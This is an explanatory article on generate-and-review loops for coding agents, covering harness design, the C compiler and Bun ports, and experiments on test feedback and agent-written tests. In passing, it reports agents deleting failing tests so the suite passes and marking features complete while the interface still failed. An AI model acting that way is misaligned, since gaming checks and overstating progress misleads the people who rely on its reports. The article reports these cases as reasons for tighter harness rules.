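# Test-driven generate-and-review loops for coding agents, and why open-ended quality review lacks a target

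## How a generate-and-review loop works

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) that repeatedly reads files, edits code and runs commands until it stops or is stopped. At first, programmers typed a request, read the result and typed the next request. During 2025 and 2026, some began to leave agents running alone for an hour, a night or longer. An agent running this way works in a generate-and-review loop. It builds one feature, runs tests, fixes whatever fails and goes on to the next feature, and every so often it reviews and revises the code written so far.

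The runs can be long. In *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes an agent that worked for around an hour on a typing-practice app, checking the result in a web browser several times. The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) notes in *Long-running Agents* that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has reported more than 30 hours of unattended coding in internal tests, including a run that produced an 11,000-line workplace chat app. Nobody watches an agent for 30 hours, so the loop must include a check for whether a piece of work is finished.

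### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own only produces text. It can write the command to run a set of tests, but another program has to run that command and feed the output back to the model. That program, together with the files and tools around the model, is the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a reading of the source code of eleven coding harnesses, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. It counts everything except the model as part of the harness, including the tools, the rules on what may run without a person's approval, and the choice of what text to give the model at each step.

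The smallest of the eleven harnesses, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of Python, which implement a loop, one tool (the command line), a list of past messages, and limits on cost and steps. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different models and dates, but it shows how little code the basic mechanism needs.

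In the inner loop, the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The programmer Simon Willison describes the same process when he defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition Osmani (2026) repeats in *Agent Harness Engineering*. The loop normally ends when the model writes a closing message instead of another command.

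In *The Coming Loop*, Ronacher (2026) describes an outer loop as starting when the model would ordinarily report that it is done. The harness then determines whether the work is finished. If not, it continues the session, starts a fresh one or passes the task to another machine. In *Loop Engineering*, Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent that runs tests and revises its change within one session is in its inner loop, while a program that starts a new session whenever a build fails is an outer loop. According to Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, the result of one turn must also change what happens on the next, or the process is just a scheduled task.

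### One cycle on a to-do list app

Suppose someone wants a small to-do list app and writes down its features, starting with adding a task, marking it done, giving it a due date and showing what is overdue. The first three already work. The harness starts a new agent session and gives it standing instructions, the feature list and a file of notes from earlier sessions.

The agent takes the next unfinished item, a feature that lists overdue tasks. Before building the feature, it writes a test. The test creates one task due yesterday and one due tomorrow, requests the overdue tasks, and passes only if the response contains just the task due yesterday. The agent runs the test, which fails because the feature doesn't exist yet. The agent then writes the feature, and the test passes.

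Next the agent runs every test in the project, and an older one fails. That test adds a task with no due date and opens the task list, and the new code crashes when it compares the missing date with today's. The agent fixes the comparison and reruns all the tests, which now pass. It commits the change (saves a snapshot in the version-control system Git), ticks the feature off the feature list and records in the notes that tasks may lack a due date. The session ends, and the harness starts another for the next feature.

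After every third feature, the harness sends a different instruction, something like "review quality and fix". The agent reads the code, moves a date comparison duplicated in two files into one function, and renames some variables. It might also replace the plain file that stores the tasks with a database, or add a guard against due dates in the year 9999. The tests pass both before and after these changes.

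In outline:

```
while the feature list has unfinished items:
    start a fresh agent session with the list and the notes
    pick the next feature
    write a test for it and watch the test fail
    repeat:
        edit the code and run every test
    until all tests pass             # DECISION 1: good enough?
    commit, tick off the feature, update the notes
    if this was the third feature since the last review:
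        repeat:
            review the code, fix what turns up, run every test
        until ...                    # DECISION 2: good enough?
        commit
```

The `while` at the top is the outer loop. The inner loop has no line of its own because it runs inside every step where the agent edits or reviews something. At the first `until`, the test program exits with a code for success or failure, which the harness can read without calling a model. The second `until` has no condition after it because the instruction didn't include one.

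Apart from the review pass, this is close to the cycle that Osmani (2026) describes for real projects in *Self-Improving Coding Agents*: pick a task, implement it, run the checks, commit, update the list, clear the agent's memory and repeat. Clearing the memory helps because a model can take in only so much text at once, and its work tends to get worse as that space fills. Anything the agent will need later therefore goes into files. According to AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's engineers keep the feature list in JSON, a strict data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it than prose notes. Osmani notes that their instructions also forbid removing or editing tests, since agents would otherwise delete failing tests to make the suite pass.

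The loop's designer can choose how often to review. A later Anthropic harness had separate agents for planning, building and judging. At first, the judging agent inspected each feature as the builder finished it. With a stronger model, Anthropic moved to a single inspection at the end of the run.

### Kinds of test, and the order of work

A *unit test* runs one small piece of a program by itself and compares the result with an expected value. The overdue test is a unit test if it runs only the function that picks out overdue tasks. An *end-to-end test* runs the whole program the way a user would. Here, it would open the app in a browser, type a task, set the date to yesterday, click "overdue" and check what appears on the screen.

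A program can fail even when each of its parts works. Anthropic had a single agent build a tool for making video games. The result looked right at first, with game characters on the screen, but the characters didn't respond to any key. The fault was in the connection between the characters' definitions and the part of the program that runs the game, and a unit test of either side could easily miss it. Anthropic's judging agent looked for such faults by clicking through the running application.

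A *regression test* is a test, of either size, used to catch behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. In an experiment they have designed, Lulla and colleagues treat every test that passes at the starting point as a regression test. The overdue test becomes one as soon as the agent commits the feature, and from then on it can catch later changes that break that feature.

Test-driven development, the practice of writing a test before the code, is much older than coding agents. The programmer Kent Beck developed it in the mid-1990s. In *Canon TDD*, he recalls writing a testing tool for a client in 1994 and demonstrating the method at a conference in October 1995. Programmers call the cycle "red, green, refactor". Shore (2005) describes a programmer writing about five lines of test, running them and seeing the testing tool's status bar turn red, then writing about five lines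 of code and seeing the bar turn green. Each step takes around 30 seconds. The programmer then refactors, which means changing how the code is organised without changing what it does.

Beck's full version starts with a list of test scenarios. The programmer turns exactly one of them into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, optionally refactors, and repeats this until the list is empty. Each round has a definite end when the test passes, and the whole process has one when the list is empty, but refactoring has no definite end.

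Refactoring, the third step, once had something closer to a target. In *Test-Driven Development By Example*, the 2002 book that set out the method, Beck described the step as eliminating all the duplication that came from getting the test to work, which a second person could check. By December 2023, when Beck published *Canon TDD*, the step had become optional, and Beck warned against refactoring further than the session needs and against generalising too early. "Duplication is a hint, not a command," Beck writes there. In the to-do app, the same date comparison appears in two files, and whether to merge the two copies depends on whether their uses will stay alike. A programmer who knows the coming features may be able to judge that, but the test suite can't settle it because it passes either way.

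### From Beck's list to loop engineering

Letting a language model criticise and revise its own work dates from 2023, at least in the form that matters here. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. One of their tasks was making code more readable, which they count among the "hard-to-define goals". They measured readability by having GPT-4 estimate what share of the variables had suitable names, which is only one of the things a programmer might mean by readable. On a task with a measurable aim, making programs run faster, the model succeeded on 27.5% of programs when its comments were specific, 26.0% when they were generic ("improve the efficiency of the code") and 24.8% with no comments. The results are in the expected order, but the differences are small.

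*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added tests to the loop. GPT-4 wrote up to six unit tests for a problem, ran its solution against them, wrote a short note on what had gone wrong and tried again. Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust to see what each part contributed.

| Procedure | Problems solved |
|---|---|
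| One attempt, no revision | 60% |
| Revision with tests, no written note | 60% |
| Revision with written notes, no tests | 52% |
| Revision with both | 68% |

The drop from 60% to 52% is weak evidence, because it amounts to only four of 50 problems and the model is long out of date. Shinn and colleagues' explanation is more interesting than the number. Without tests, the agent couldn't tell when a program was already correct, so it never stopped early and went on to damage working code. Tests alone didn't improve on a single attempt either, until the agent also wrote down what the failures meant.

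The outer loop arrived in July 2025, when the programmer Geoffrey Huntley published the "Ralph Wiggum" technique. In its purest form it is one line for the command shell:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Huntley's one-line Ralph loop feeds a file of instructions to an agent, waits for the agent to exit, and repeats this with a blank memory, while the work accumulates in the project's files. The loop has no stopping condition, so a person has to stop it. In *A Brief History of Ralph*, Dex (2026) recalls that Huntley called running it too long "overbaking", which could leave a project with features like post-quantum cryptography (encryption meant to withstand quantum computers). Dex was also disappointed with a personal productivity app built from specifications that a loop wrote and nobody read. Dex concluded that people who don't know what end state they want, or how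 they would test it, probably won't know what to do with the result.

Dex used another run only for review, with no new features. He spent an hour, half of it with an experienced engineer, writing down coding standards for a messy codebase, then set a loop to make the code match them. Six hours later the agent reported that it had finished. The team mostly liked the result but never merged it because it conflicted with newer changes.

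Makers of coding agents soon built the technique into their products. According to Lulla and colleagues, Anthropic added `/loop`, a command for recurring runs, to Claude Code in March 2026. OpenAI added goals with machine-checkable completion conditions to Codex in April, and Anthropic followed with `/goal` in Claude Code in May. In early June, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that the job was now to write loops that prompt Claude. Within days, Osmani's *Loop Engineering* (2026) gave the practice its name. Sceptics called it "a renamed cron job", referring to the scheduler that Unix systems have had for decades.

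Lulla and colleagues found no systematic evidence for the benefits that advocates of automated agent loops claim. They searched 36,487 open-source projects and confirmed such loops in 217. In 180 of those, events in the project triggered the loop, which was usually an automatic review of a proposed change. The search could not detect loops that run on a programmer's own machine, so the count is weak evidence of how people build software overnight. The results do suggest that review is a large part of what people automate in open-source projects.

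### What decides "good enough"

With Claude Code's `/goal` command, a second model checks a stated condition each time the agent tries to stop, and sends the agent back to work if the condition doesn't hold. Osmani (2026) points out in *Practical Loop Engineering* that this second model reads the session record to see whether the agent has met the stated rules, and doesn't assess the work itself. That is enough for a page-speed score of 90 or a passing test suite. Osmani's example of an unsuitable goal is "keep going until this UI design is good", which doesn't specify who must find the design good or how to check that they do.

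Macedo classified fifty loops from a public catalogue and found that 35 rely mainly on a deterministic check or a fixed rule, 11 on a model's judgement and one on a person's. Macedo holds that a goal of pure judgement can't drive a loop, because it provides no reproducible check for when to stop. Ronacher is less strict, and holds that a harness needs only a signal useful enough to drive another iteration, which can be another model's opinion. Ronacher has seen loops do very well at translating programs between languages and at performance experiments, but much less well at writing code that has to last.

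The review step easily meets Ronacher's condition, because a reviewer can nearly always find something to change in a codebase, including the to-do app's. The instruction "review quality and fix" will therefore keep producing reasons for another round, but it doesn't specify when to stop. The test step, by contrast, ends when every test passes.

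## How a failing test tells an agent what to do

A test suite can end a loop because each test is a concrete target: a condition, stated in advance, that a program can check on the code as it stands. A concrete target gives the agent a verdict on the present code, a pointer to what is missing, and an end point. Here is the overdue test from the to-do app, written in Python:

```
def test_overdue_lists_only_past_tasks():
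    app = TodoApp(today=date(2026, 3, 10))
    app.add("Pay rent", due=date(2026, 3, 9))
    app.add("Buy milk", due=date(2026, 3, 11))
    assert app.overdue() == ["Pay rent"]
```

Suppose the agent's first attempt returns every task that has a due date. The testing tool then prints something like this:

```
AssertionError: assert ['Pay rent', 'Buy milk'] == ['Pay rent']
  Left contains one more item: 'Buy milk'
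test_todo.py:9: AssertionError
1 failed, 11 passed
```

The last line shows that the test failed. The extra item, "Buy milk", isn't due until tomorrow, so the agent will probably look for a missing date comparison. The agent can move on once `overdue()` returns only "Pay rent", as the test requires.

The pointer here is fairly weak, because it shows a wrong result but not the line that causes it. If the agent had instead misspelled a function's name, Python would print the bad name and the line where it occurs. *Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) measured how much this difference matters for very small models on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The models repaired 50–67% of programs that crashed on an undefined name, depending on the setup, and 4–24% of programs that ran but gave a wrong answer.

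### The C compiler project

A project can also have a clear verdict and end point but no usable pointer. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes one such project. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and this one had to be able to compile Linux. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

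The harness was an endless loop much like Huntley's. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by writing a small text file that the others could see. It then merged its changes into the shared copy and removed the file. No agent was in charge, and each usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious.

Carlini worked mostly on the tests and the agents' working environment. Carlini wanted the verifier (the tests and scripts that check whether the compiler works) to be nearly perfect, because the agents would work towards whatever it accepted. If it accepted a compiler that mistranslates certain programs, nothing would prompt the agents to look for those programs. So Carlini collected high-quality test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source software, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them.

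The form of the test output mattered too. The harness printed at most a few lines and wrote the details to a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find both. Agents would spend hours running tests if left alone, so a fast option ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample on every run so that it could recognise a regression. The samples varied between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

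While many separate tests were failing, the work was easy to divide because each agent could take a different one. Once the suite reached a 99% pass rate, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. This stopped working with the Linux kernel because compiling it is one enormous task. The agents could tell that the kernel didn't work, but not which of its many files the compiler was getting wrong. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so running 16 agents didn't help.

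Carlini's solution was to use GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle, meaning a trusted reference that settles what is right. The new harness worked like this:

1. It compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, and the rest with the agents' compiler.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the agents' share of the files.
3. If the kernel failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the fault.

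Different agents could now work on different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required another search. The kernel still had to work, but a failure now pointed to a small group of files.

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing functions when they added new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration, an automatic run of the tests on each change, and stricter rules to keep new commits from breaking old code. New features and fixes still often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to remove the compiler's last limitations but only partly succeeded. For example, one piece of Linux's start-up code for x86 processors has to fit in 32 kilobytes, but the agents' compiler produced more than 60, so it hands that piece to GCC.

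Some agents had jobs with no such target. One merged duplicate code, and another criticised the design as a Rust developer might and restructured the project. Carlini rates the resulting code as reasonable but nowhere near what an expert would write. The project is weak evidence that the missing target was the cause. One agent worked on speed, which is easy to measure, and the compiler's output was still less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation turned off.

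### Feature lists and inherited tests

Carlini could draw on existing test suites for C, but a new app has none. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) therefore devotes the first session to turning the user's request into a long list of requirements, with no feature work. The list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, according to a case study by the software company ZenML. Each feature had test steps and a flag reading `passes: false`. One entry requires the "new chat" button to create a fresh conversation, and its steps start with opening the main page and clicking the button. In later sessions, the agent is allowed to change only the flag, according to the Chinese-language notes Seven Mental.

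The flags that are still false show what is missing, and the work ends when none are left. This helped with a known fault of models at the time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared its context limit. The weak part of the design is that the agent sets the flags itself. A summary titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* notes that agents often marked features complete based on unit tests while the user interface was failing. The harness therefore had them test each feature in a browser before changing its flag.

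A port, which translates an existing program into another language, can start with a much better target because the old program's tests already describe what the new one must do. The clearest case is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days that May. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite of about a million checks could run on both versions.

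The suite served as the target only in the last stage. The agents first translated 1,448 files by following a written guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, and at that point none of the code worked. They then fixed the errors that the Rust compiler reported, got Bun's main commands running, and finally worked through the failing tests. Two reviewing agents also looked for bugs in each translated file. One bug they caught would have freed the same memory twice, in code that compiled without errors.

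On 9 May, 99.8% of the test suite passed. Sumner said at the time that there was still a "very high chance" of throwing all the code away, according to devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust*. The agents could use the pass rate to see how much work was left, but Sumner also wanted to see how closely the new code matched the old before deciding whether to merge it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* records that the team followed the merge with 11 rounds of security review and round-the-clock fuzzing (running the program on masses of generated inputs). Willison (2026) found that the Rust version was running inside Claude Code by July.

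Sumner wanted to port Bun from Zig to Rust because it kept having memory bugs, even though the team ran the test suite on every commit. The tests could check that the new Bun behaved like the old one, but for the memory bugs, Sumner relied on the Rust compiler, which catches many of them before the program runs.

### Experiments on what the feedback contains

None of these projects had a comparison group, so it's unclear how much the test results contributed. In McAndrews's direct comparison, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) solved an average of 76.6 of the 164 HumanEval problems in one attempt, and 94.0 when it could see the error messages and revise up to three times. McAndrews also ran an automated search over more elaborate setups, with extra revision stages or a separate model call to analyse each error. The best one solved 98.2,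 a gain small enough to be noise.

McAndrews concludes that feedback from running the code matters more than the shape of the pipeline. The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the revising model had more attempts, and the tests that guided its revisions also scored the result.

The same experiments give better evidence for having a stopping point. When McAndrews let the model keep revising after the tests passed, it broke 33 of the 76 programs it had got right on the first attempt. A code-specialised model of the same size broke 19 of 132.

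To separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts, an experiment has to give every condition the same number of attempts. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) did this with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, using 290 cases in which a model had already failed a problem eight times. Every condition allowed four more attempts, and a solution also had to pass tests the model never saw.

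| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a fresh start) | 26 |
| Its failed program and up to six failed checks | 26 |
| The failed checks without the program | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice in the same layout | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The generic advice serves as a placebo because it looks like feedback but contains nothing about what went wrong. Real test results beat it by 26 to 11, so the content mattered, although this advantage reversed in a separate sample of 60 cases. But the models did just as well when they discarded the failed program and started again as they did with test results. Seeing the failed program seems to have held them back, and the test results only made up for that. İşcan can't tell whether the program itself or the longer prompt caused this.

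In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite İşcan's study for the idea that a failing test is "an executable counterexample", and that feedback helps by refuting the program. Their survey doesn't mention that feedback tied with starting again. That result matters a great deal for short problems but probably less for long projects, because an agent can discard its last change to a 100,000-line compiler but can't rewrite the whole compiler every time a test fails.

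In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) used larger models, though still old ones. They compared giving the model test output with simply asking it to repair the code, which implies that the code is wrong but not where. On 394 Python tasks, GPT-4o repaired 60.4% with test output and 57.5% with the bare request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 66.6% with test output and 62.5% with the bare request. In a smaller Java experiment with GPT-4o-mini, the bare request did slightly better, with 43 repairs out of 50 against 41 with test output, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

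Lalonde and colleagues suggest that the Java tests gave little guidance because their checks had no custom messages, which may explain the result. When such a check fails, the model learns that some condition was false but not what the program returned, which adds little to "The code is wrong. Please fix it." The bugs were also easy, and the same model planted and repaired them. In all these experiments, the program was short enough for the model to read in full and find the fault without help. I expect a pointer to the fault would help more in a large codebase, where finding the right file is much of the work, but none of these experiments tests that.

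A checker can direct an agent to a fault more precisely when it can identify the cause. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (Rinard, 2026) describes a compiler whose optimisation steps must each supply a formal argument that they have preserved the program's meaning. A checker tests 31 conditions and, when it rejects an argument, records the step responsible and the conditions that failed. Agents that received these records, along with similar ones from other tests, repaired every defect the testing had found. Rinard didn't try the repairs without the records, so we don't know how much they helped.

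### Knowing which tests to run

An agent has to run a test to learn whether it passes. In a large project, running every test can take too long, but running only the tests near the changed file misses code elsewhere that depends on that file. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes a tool that uses names, imports and function calls to work out which tests exercise which source files, and saves this map as a text file. After a change, the agent searches the map for the files it touched, runs the tests listed for them and fixes any failures.

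Alonso and colleagues tried three sets of instructions on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified, using a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer. The first was the ordinary prompt. The second told the agent to follow test-driven development. The third did too, and added a map of which existing tests the agent's change might break.

| Instructions | Patches produced | Issues resolved | Previously passing tests broken |
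|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86 | 31 | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) |
| Test-driven development | 75 | 31 | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) |
| Test-driven development and map | 74 | 29 | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |

Telling the agent to follow test-driven development made regressions more common. Alonso and colleagues think the long instructions crowded out information about the code, and that the agent attempted bigger changes without knowing which tests to check afterwards. With the map, the agent caused 70% fewer regressions than with the ordinary prompt.

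These percentages depend on very few patches. Under the test-driven instructions, four patches that broke every test they could break account for 683 of the 799 failures. With the map, the agent produced no patch for those four issues. The share of patches that broke at least one test hardly differed, at 30% with the ordinary prompt, 33% with the test-driven instructions and 33% with the map. So the map may have prevented a few very damaging patches, partly because the agent gave up more often, but there is little sign that it made the typical patch safer. Alonso and colleagues also caution that the instructions may not make stronger models perform worse.

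The result is still a useful warning about prompts. An instruction to write tests first describes how to work, but it doesn't identify which existing behaviour the agent's change might break.

### When the signal is unreliable

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. The developer of KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing clusters of servers, described one in an article for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF). The developer worked alone with two coding agents and used test results to decide which changes to accept. One drag-and-drop test passed about 85% of the time, so good changes got stuck at random and weak ones got through. It took three days to trace the problem to the timing of an animation.

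A person who knows that a test is flaky runs it again and moves on, but an agent that trusts the failure will look for a fault in code that may be fine. If the next run passes by chance, the agent's change may seem to have worked, and the loop may stop without good reason.

Many faults in web apps are visible only in a browser. The server can run without errors even when a form has no submit button. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes TDDev, a system built to turn such faults into feedback an agent can act on. A language model tests the app by reading a description of the page, clicking and typing through a list of steps, and comparing the outcome with the expected one. If the test fails, the coding agent gets a short report. An example for a login feature lists the steps completed (opening the page, filling in the email and password)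 and then identifies the missing submit button as the point of failure.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 20 web apps. The comparison agent received the same acceptance tests in writing but had no browser tester or repair loop. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both coder and tester, the apps' score on those tests rose from 67.8% to between 83.2% and 91.5%, depending on how the loop was organised. Since the comparison agent also knew the requirements, the gain must come from checking the app and having more chances to repair it.

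The gain disappeared when the tester was poor. With the weaker model Qwen3.5 in both roles, one version of the loop scored 4.8 points higher than no loop, and the other two scored lower. None of the gains was statistically reliable. Qwen3.5 often reported its own mistakes as app failures. It would identify a button on the page, send an invalid command to click it, and report that the feature had failed. In one case, the same mistake used up all five repair rounds.

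Liang and colleagues then kept Qwen3.5 as the coder and made Sonnet the tester. The share of test runs that ended in failure fell from 56.2% to 21.3%, and the share of features the loop abandoned fell from 48.8% to 12.1%. All three versions of the loop now beat the agent without a loop, by 6.8 to 9.4 points, although only one of those gains was statistically significant. Sonnet may still make mistakes as a tester. In a separate check on ten tiny apps, each in a working and a broken version, TDDev's tester caught every planted fault but also failed the working versions in 5 of 20 tests. Liang and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error because it leads only to an unnecessary repair. That is true if the repair leaves the working code intact, but McAndrews's small models often broke working code when they made repairs.

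## Tests the agent writes for itself

The tests for the C compiler and for Bun came from people, but an agent that builds a new feature usually has to write the tests as well as the code. If it misreads the requirement, the test and the code can contain the same mistake, and the test will pass.

### When the test repeats the mistake

Suppose the feature list asks the to-do app to show "overdue tasks", and the owner means tasks whose due date has gone by. A task due today still has the rest of the day. The agent takes "overdue" to mean "due by now" and writes this test:

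```
def test_task_due_today_is_overdue():
    app = TodoApp(today=date(2026, 3, 10))
    app.add("Pay rent", due=date(2026, 3, 10))
    assert app.overdue() == ["Pay rent"]
```

The test fails because the feature doesn't exist yet, so the agent writes it:

```
def overdue(self):
    return [t.title for t in self.tasks
            if t.due and t.due <= self.today]
```

Now the test passes. The earlier test passes too, because its tasks are due yesterday and tomorrow, and the mistake affects only tasks due today. The agent commits the change. From then on, the wrong test also works as a regression test, so it will fail if anyone corrects `<=` to `<`.

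In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent gets both a bug fix and its test wrong. The agent, running GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, fixed real bugs from written reports and wrote a test for each bug in the same session. The fix was wrong for 38.3% of the bugs and the test for 27.7%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong for 10.6% of the bugs, but both were wrong for 19.9%. Tan and colleagues attribute this to a shared misreading. Some of the overlap probably comes from difficulty instead, since a confusing report would make both tasks harder even for two separate programmers.

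A valid test can also be too weak to catch a wrong fix. Of the 166 wrong fixes, 80 came with a test that failed on the old code and passed on the correct fix. These tests also passed on the agent's wrong fix, and the agent stopped there.

### Whether writing tests helps

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. All the runs used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that lets the model decide whether to write tests. Hidden tests determined whether each run resolved its issue.

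| Model | Issues where it wrote a test file | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and ranked near the top. It may still have tested its work, for example by running the project's existing tests or a one-line command, because the count covers only new files whose names mark them as tests.

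These models differ in much more than their testing habits, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write at least one test file, it began doing so on nearly every issue and produced 20% more output. It resolved 359 issues, the same number as before, with 27 gained and 27 lost. When they told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write new tests, it read 49% less text and went from 317 resolved issues to 304. DeepSeek went from 300 to 291. Gemini 3 Pro, which they encouraged to write tests, went from 371 to 366.

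None of these changes is statistically significant, but the tests may still have helped, because the data for Kimi are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Chen and colleagues also ran each prompt only once per issue, and some of the original runs used a slightly different version of the harness.

The contents of the test files may explain why they made so little difference. In all five models that wrote enough tests to compare, print statements outnumbered assertions, which check values automatically. On the issues it resolved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and 5 assertions. Printing values is a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code, but the agent then has to judge whether each value looks right. A harness that reads only the exit code can't detect a wrong value in a file of prints, because the file fails only if it crashes.

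### Checking against the old code

An agent could instead review its finished work and try to prove it wrong. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, tried this on the same 500 issues with Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model. After the agent submitted a patch (its proposed change to the code), they prompted it to "assume it is wrong until you prove otherwise". They told the agent to work out the correct result from the issue before looking at the patch's output, and gave it a long list of edge cases to try. The agent did up to three of these audits per issue.

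| Procedure | Issues resolved | Total agent steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.8% | 41,332 |
| One attempt, then up to three audits | 36.8% | 189,371 |
| Plain retries (two versions) | 42.6% and 44.2% | 139,632 and 130,564 |
| Eight attempts | 46.8% | 275,943 |
| Differential verification | 52.8% | 132,697 |

The audits used more than four times as many steps as a single attempt and resolved slightly fewer issues. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The agent rarely moved away from where it first chose to edit, so if that choice was wrong, the audits kept examining the wrong code. The audits also did worse than plain retries that took fewer steps, though the comparison is rough because the procedures had different attempt limits and stopping rules.

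Differential verification, the most successful procedure, runs the agent's test on the code with and without the patch. Suppose a user reports that the to-do app lists tasks due today as overdue. The agent changes `<=` to `<`, writes a test with a task due yesterday, and sees it pass. Running the test on the old code shows that it passed before the change too, so it doesn't check for the bug.

The full procedure works like this:

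1. The agent picks a place to edit and an approach, writes a patch, and writes a test that should reproduce the bug.
2. The harness runs the test on the patched code, then removes the patch and runs it again.
3. If the test passes both times, the patch scores zero and the search abandons that location.
4. If the test fails without the patch and passes with it, the patch scores 1.0. The score rises to 1.2 if the project's existing tests still pass and the new test runs the changed lines.
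5. A score of at least 1.0 is enough to stop the search. Otherwise the agent tries another combination, up to eight in all.

When Mohsin and colleagues left out the run on the old code, the share of resolved issues fell from 52.8% to 47.4%, about the same share as eight ordinary attempts resolved. Leaving out the early stop did not change the number resolved, but each success took 45% more steps.

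A test that fails before a patch and passes after it shows that the patch changed the behaviour the test measures, but not that the new behaviour is right. The mistaken test for tasks due today also failed at first and then passed.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a bug that made SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, print the wrong formula by leaving out the brackets around some denominators. They compare three tests of different kinds, all of which fail on the old code. They also sorted 1,578 pairs of a bug and a generated test into the same three kinds, and measured how each kind affected an agent that received the test before fixing the bug.

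| What the SymPy test checks | Correct fix | A plausible wrong fix | Change in bugs resolved with tests of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact output for two formulas | Passes | Fails | +8.5 points |
| Only that the output differs from the known wrong one | Passes | Passes | 0.0 points |
| A simplified formula that only the wrong fix prints | Fails | Passes | −3.6 points |

So a weak test gave the repairing agent no benefit on average, even though it did detect the bug.

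### Measuring a test with mutants

One way to find weak tests is to break the program on purpose. A *mutant* is a copy of the program with a small fault added. A test *kills* a mutant by failing on it, and the share of mutants a test kills is its *mutation score*.

Take a correct version of the overdue feature, which uses `t.due < self.today`, and the test from the previous section with one task due yesterday and one due tomorrow:

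| Mutant | What it lists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `>` | The task due tomorrow | Killed |
| No comparison at all | Both tasks | Killed |
| `<` becomes `<=` | The task due yesterday, as it should | Survives |

The test catches two of the three mutants. The surviving mutant shows that the test is missing a case for a task due today. A surviving mutant therefore gives the agent something definite to fix in its tests, much as a failing test does for its code.

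But the agent still needs to know the right answer for a task due today. If its own code contains the mistaken `<=`, the mutant with `<` is the correct program, and a test added to kill that mutant will enforce the agent's mistake.

Mohsin and colleagues dealt with this by training the model on issues for which they had trusted tests. The model wrote a patch and a test, and the training system generated broken variants of the patch. The model earned a reward when its test caught variants that the trusted tests had also rejected. A crash didn't count as a catch; an assertion in the test had to fail. In one of their examples, a test that only confirmed that the reported error had gone would catch at most one of eight variants, while a test with specific expected results caught all eight.

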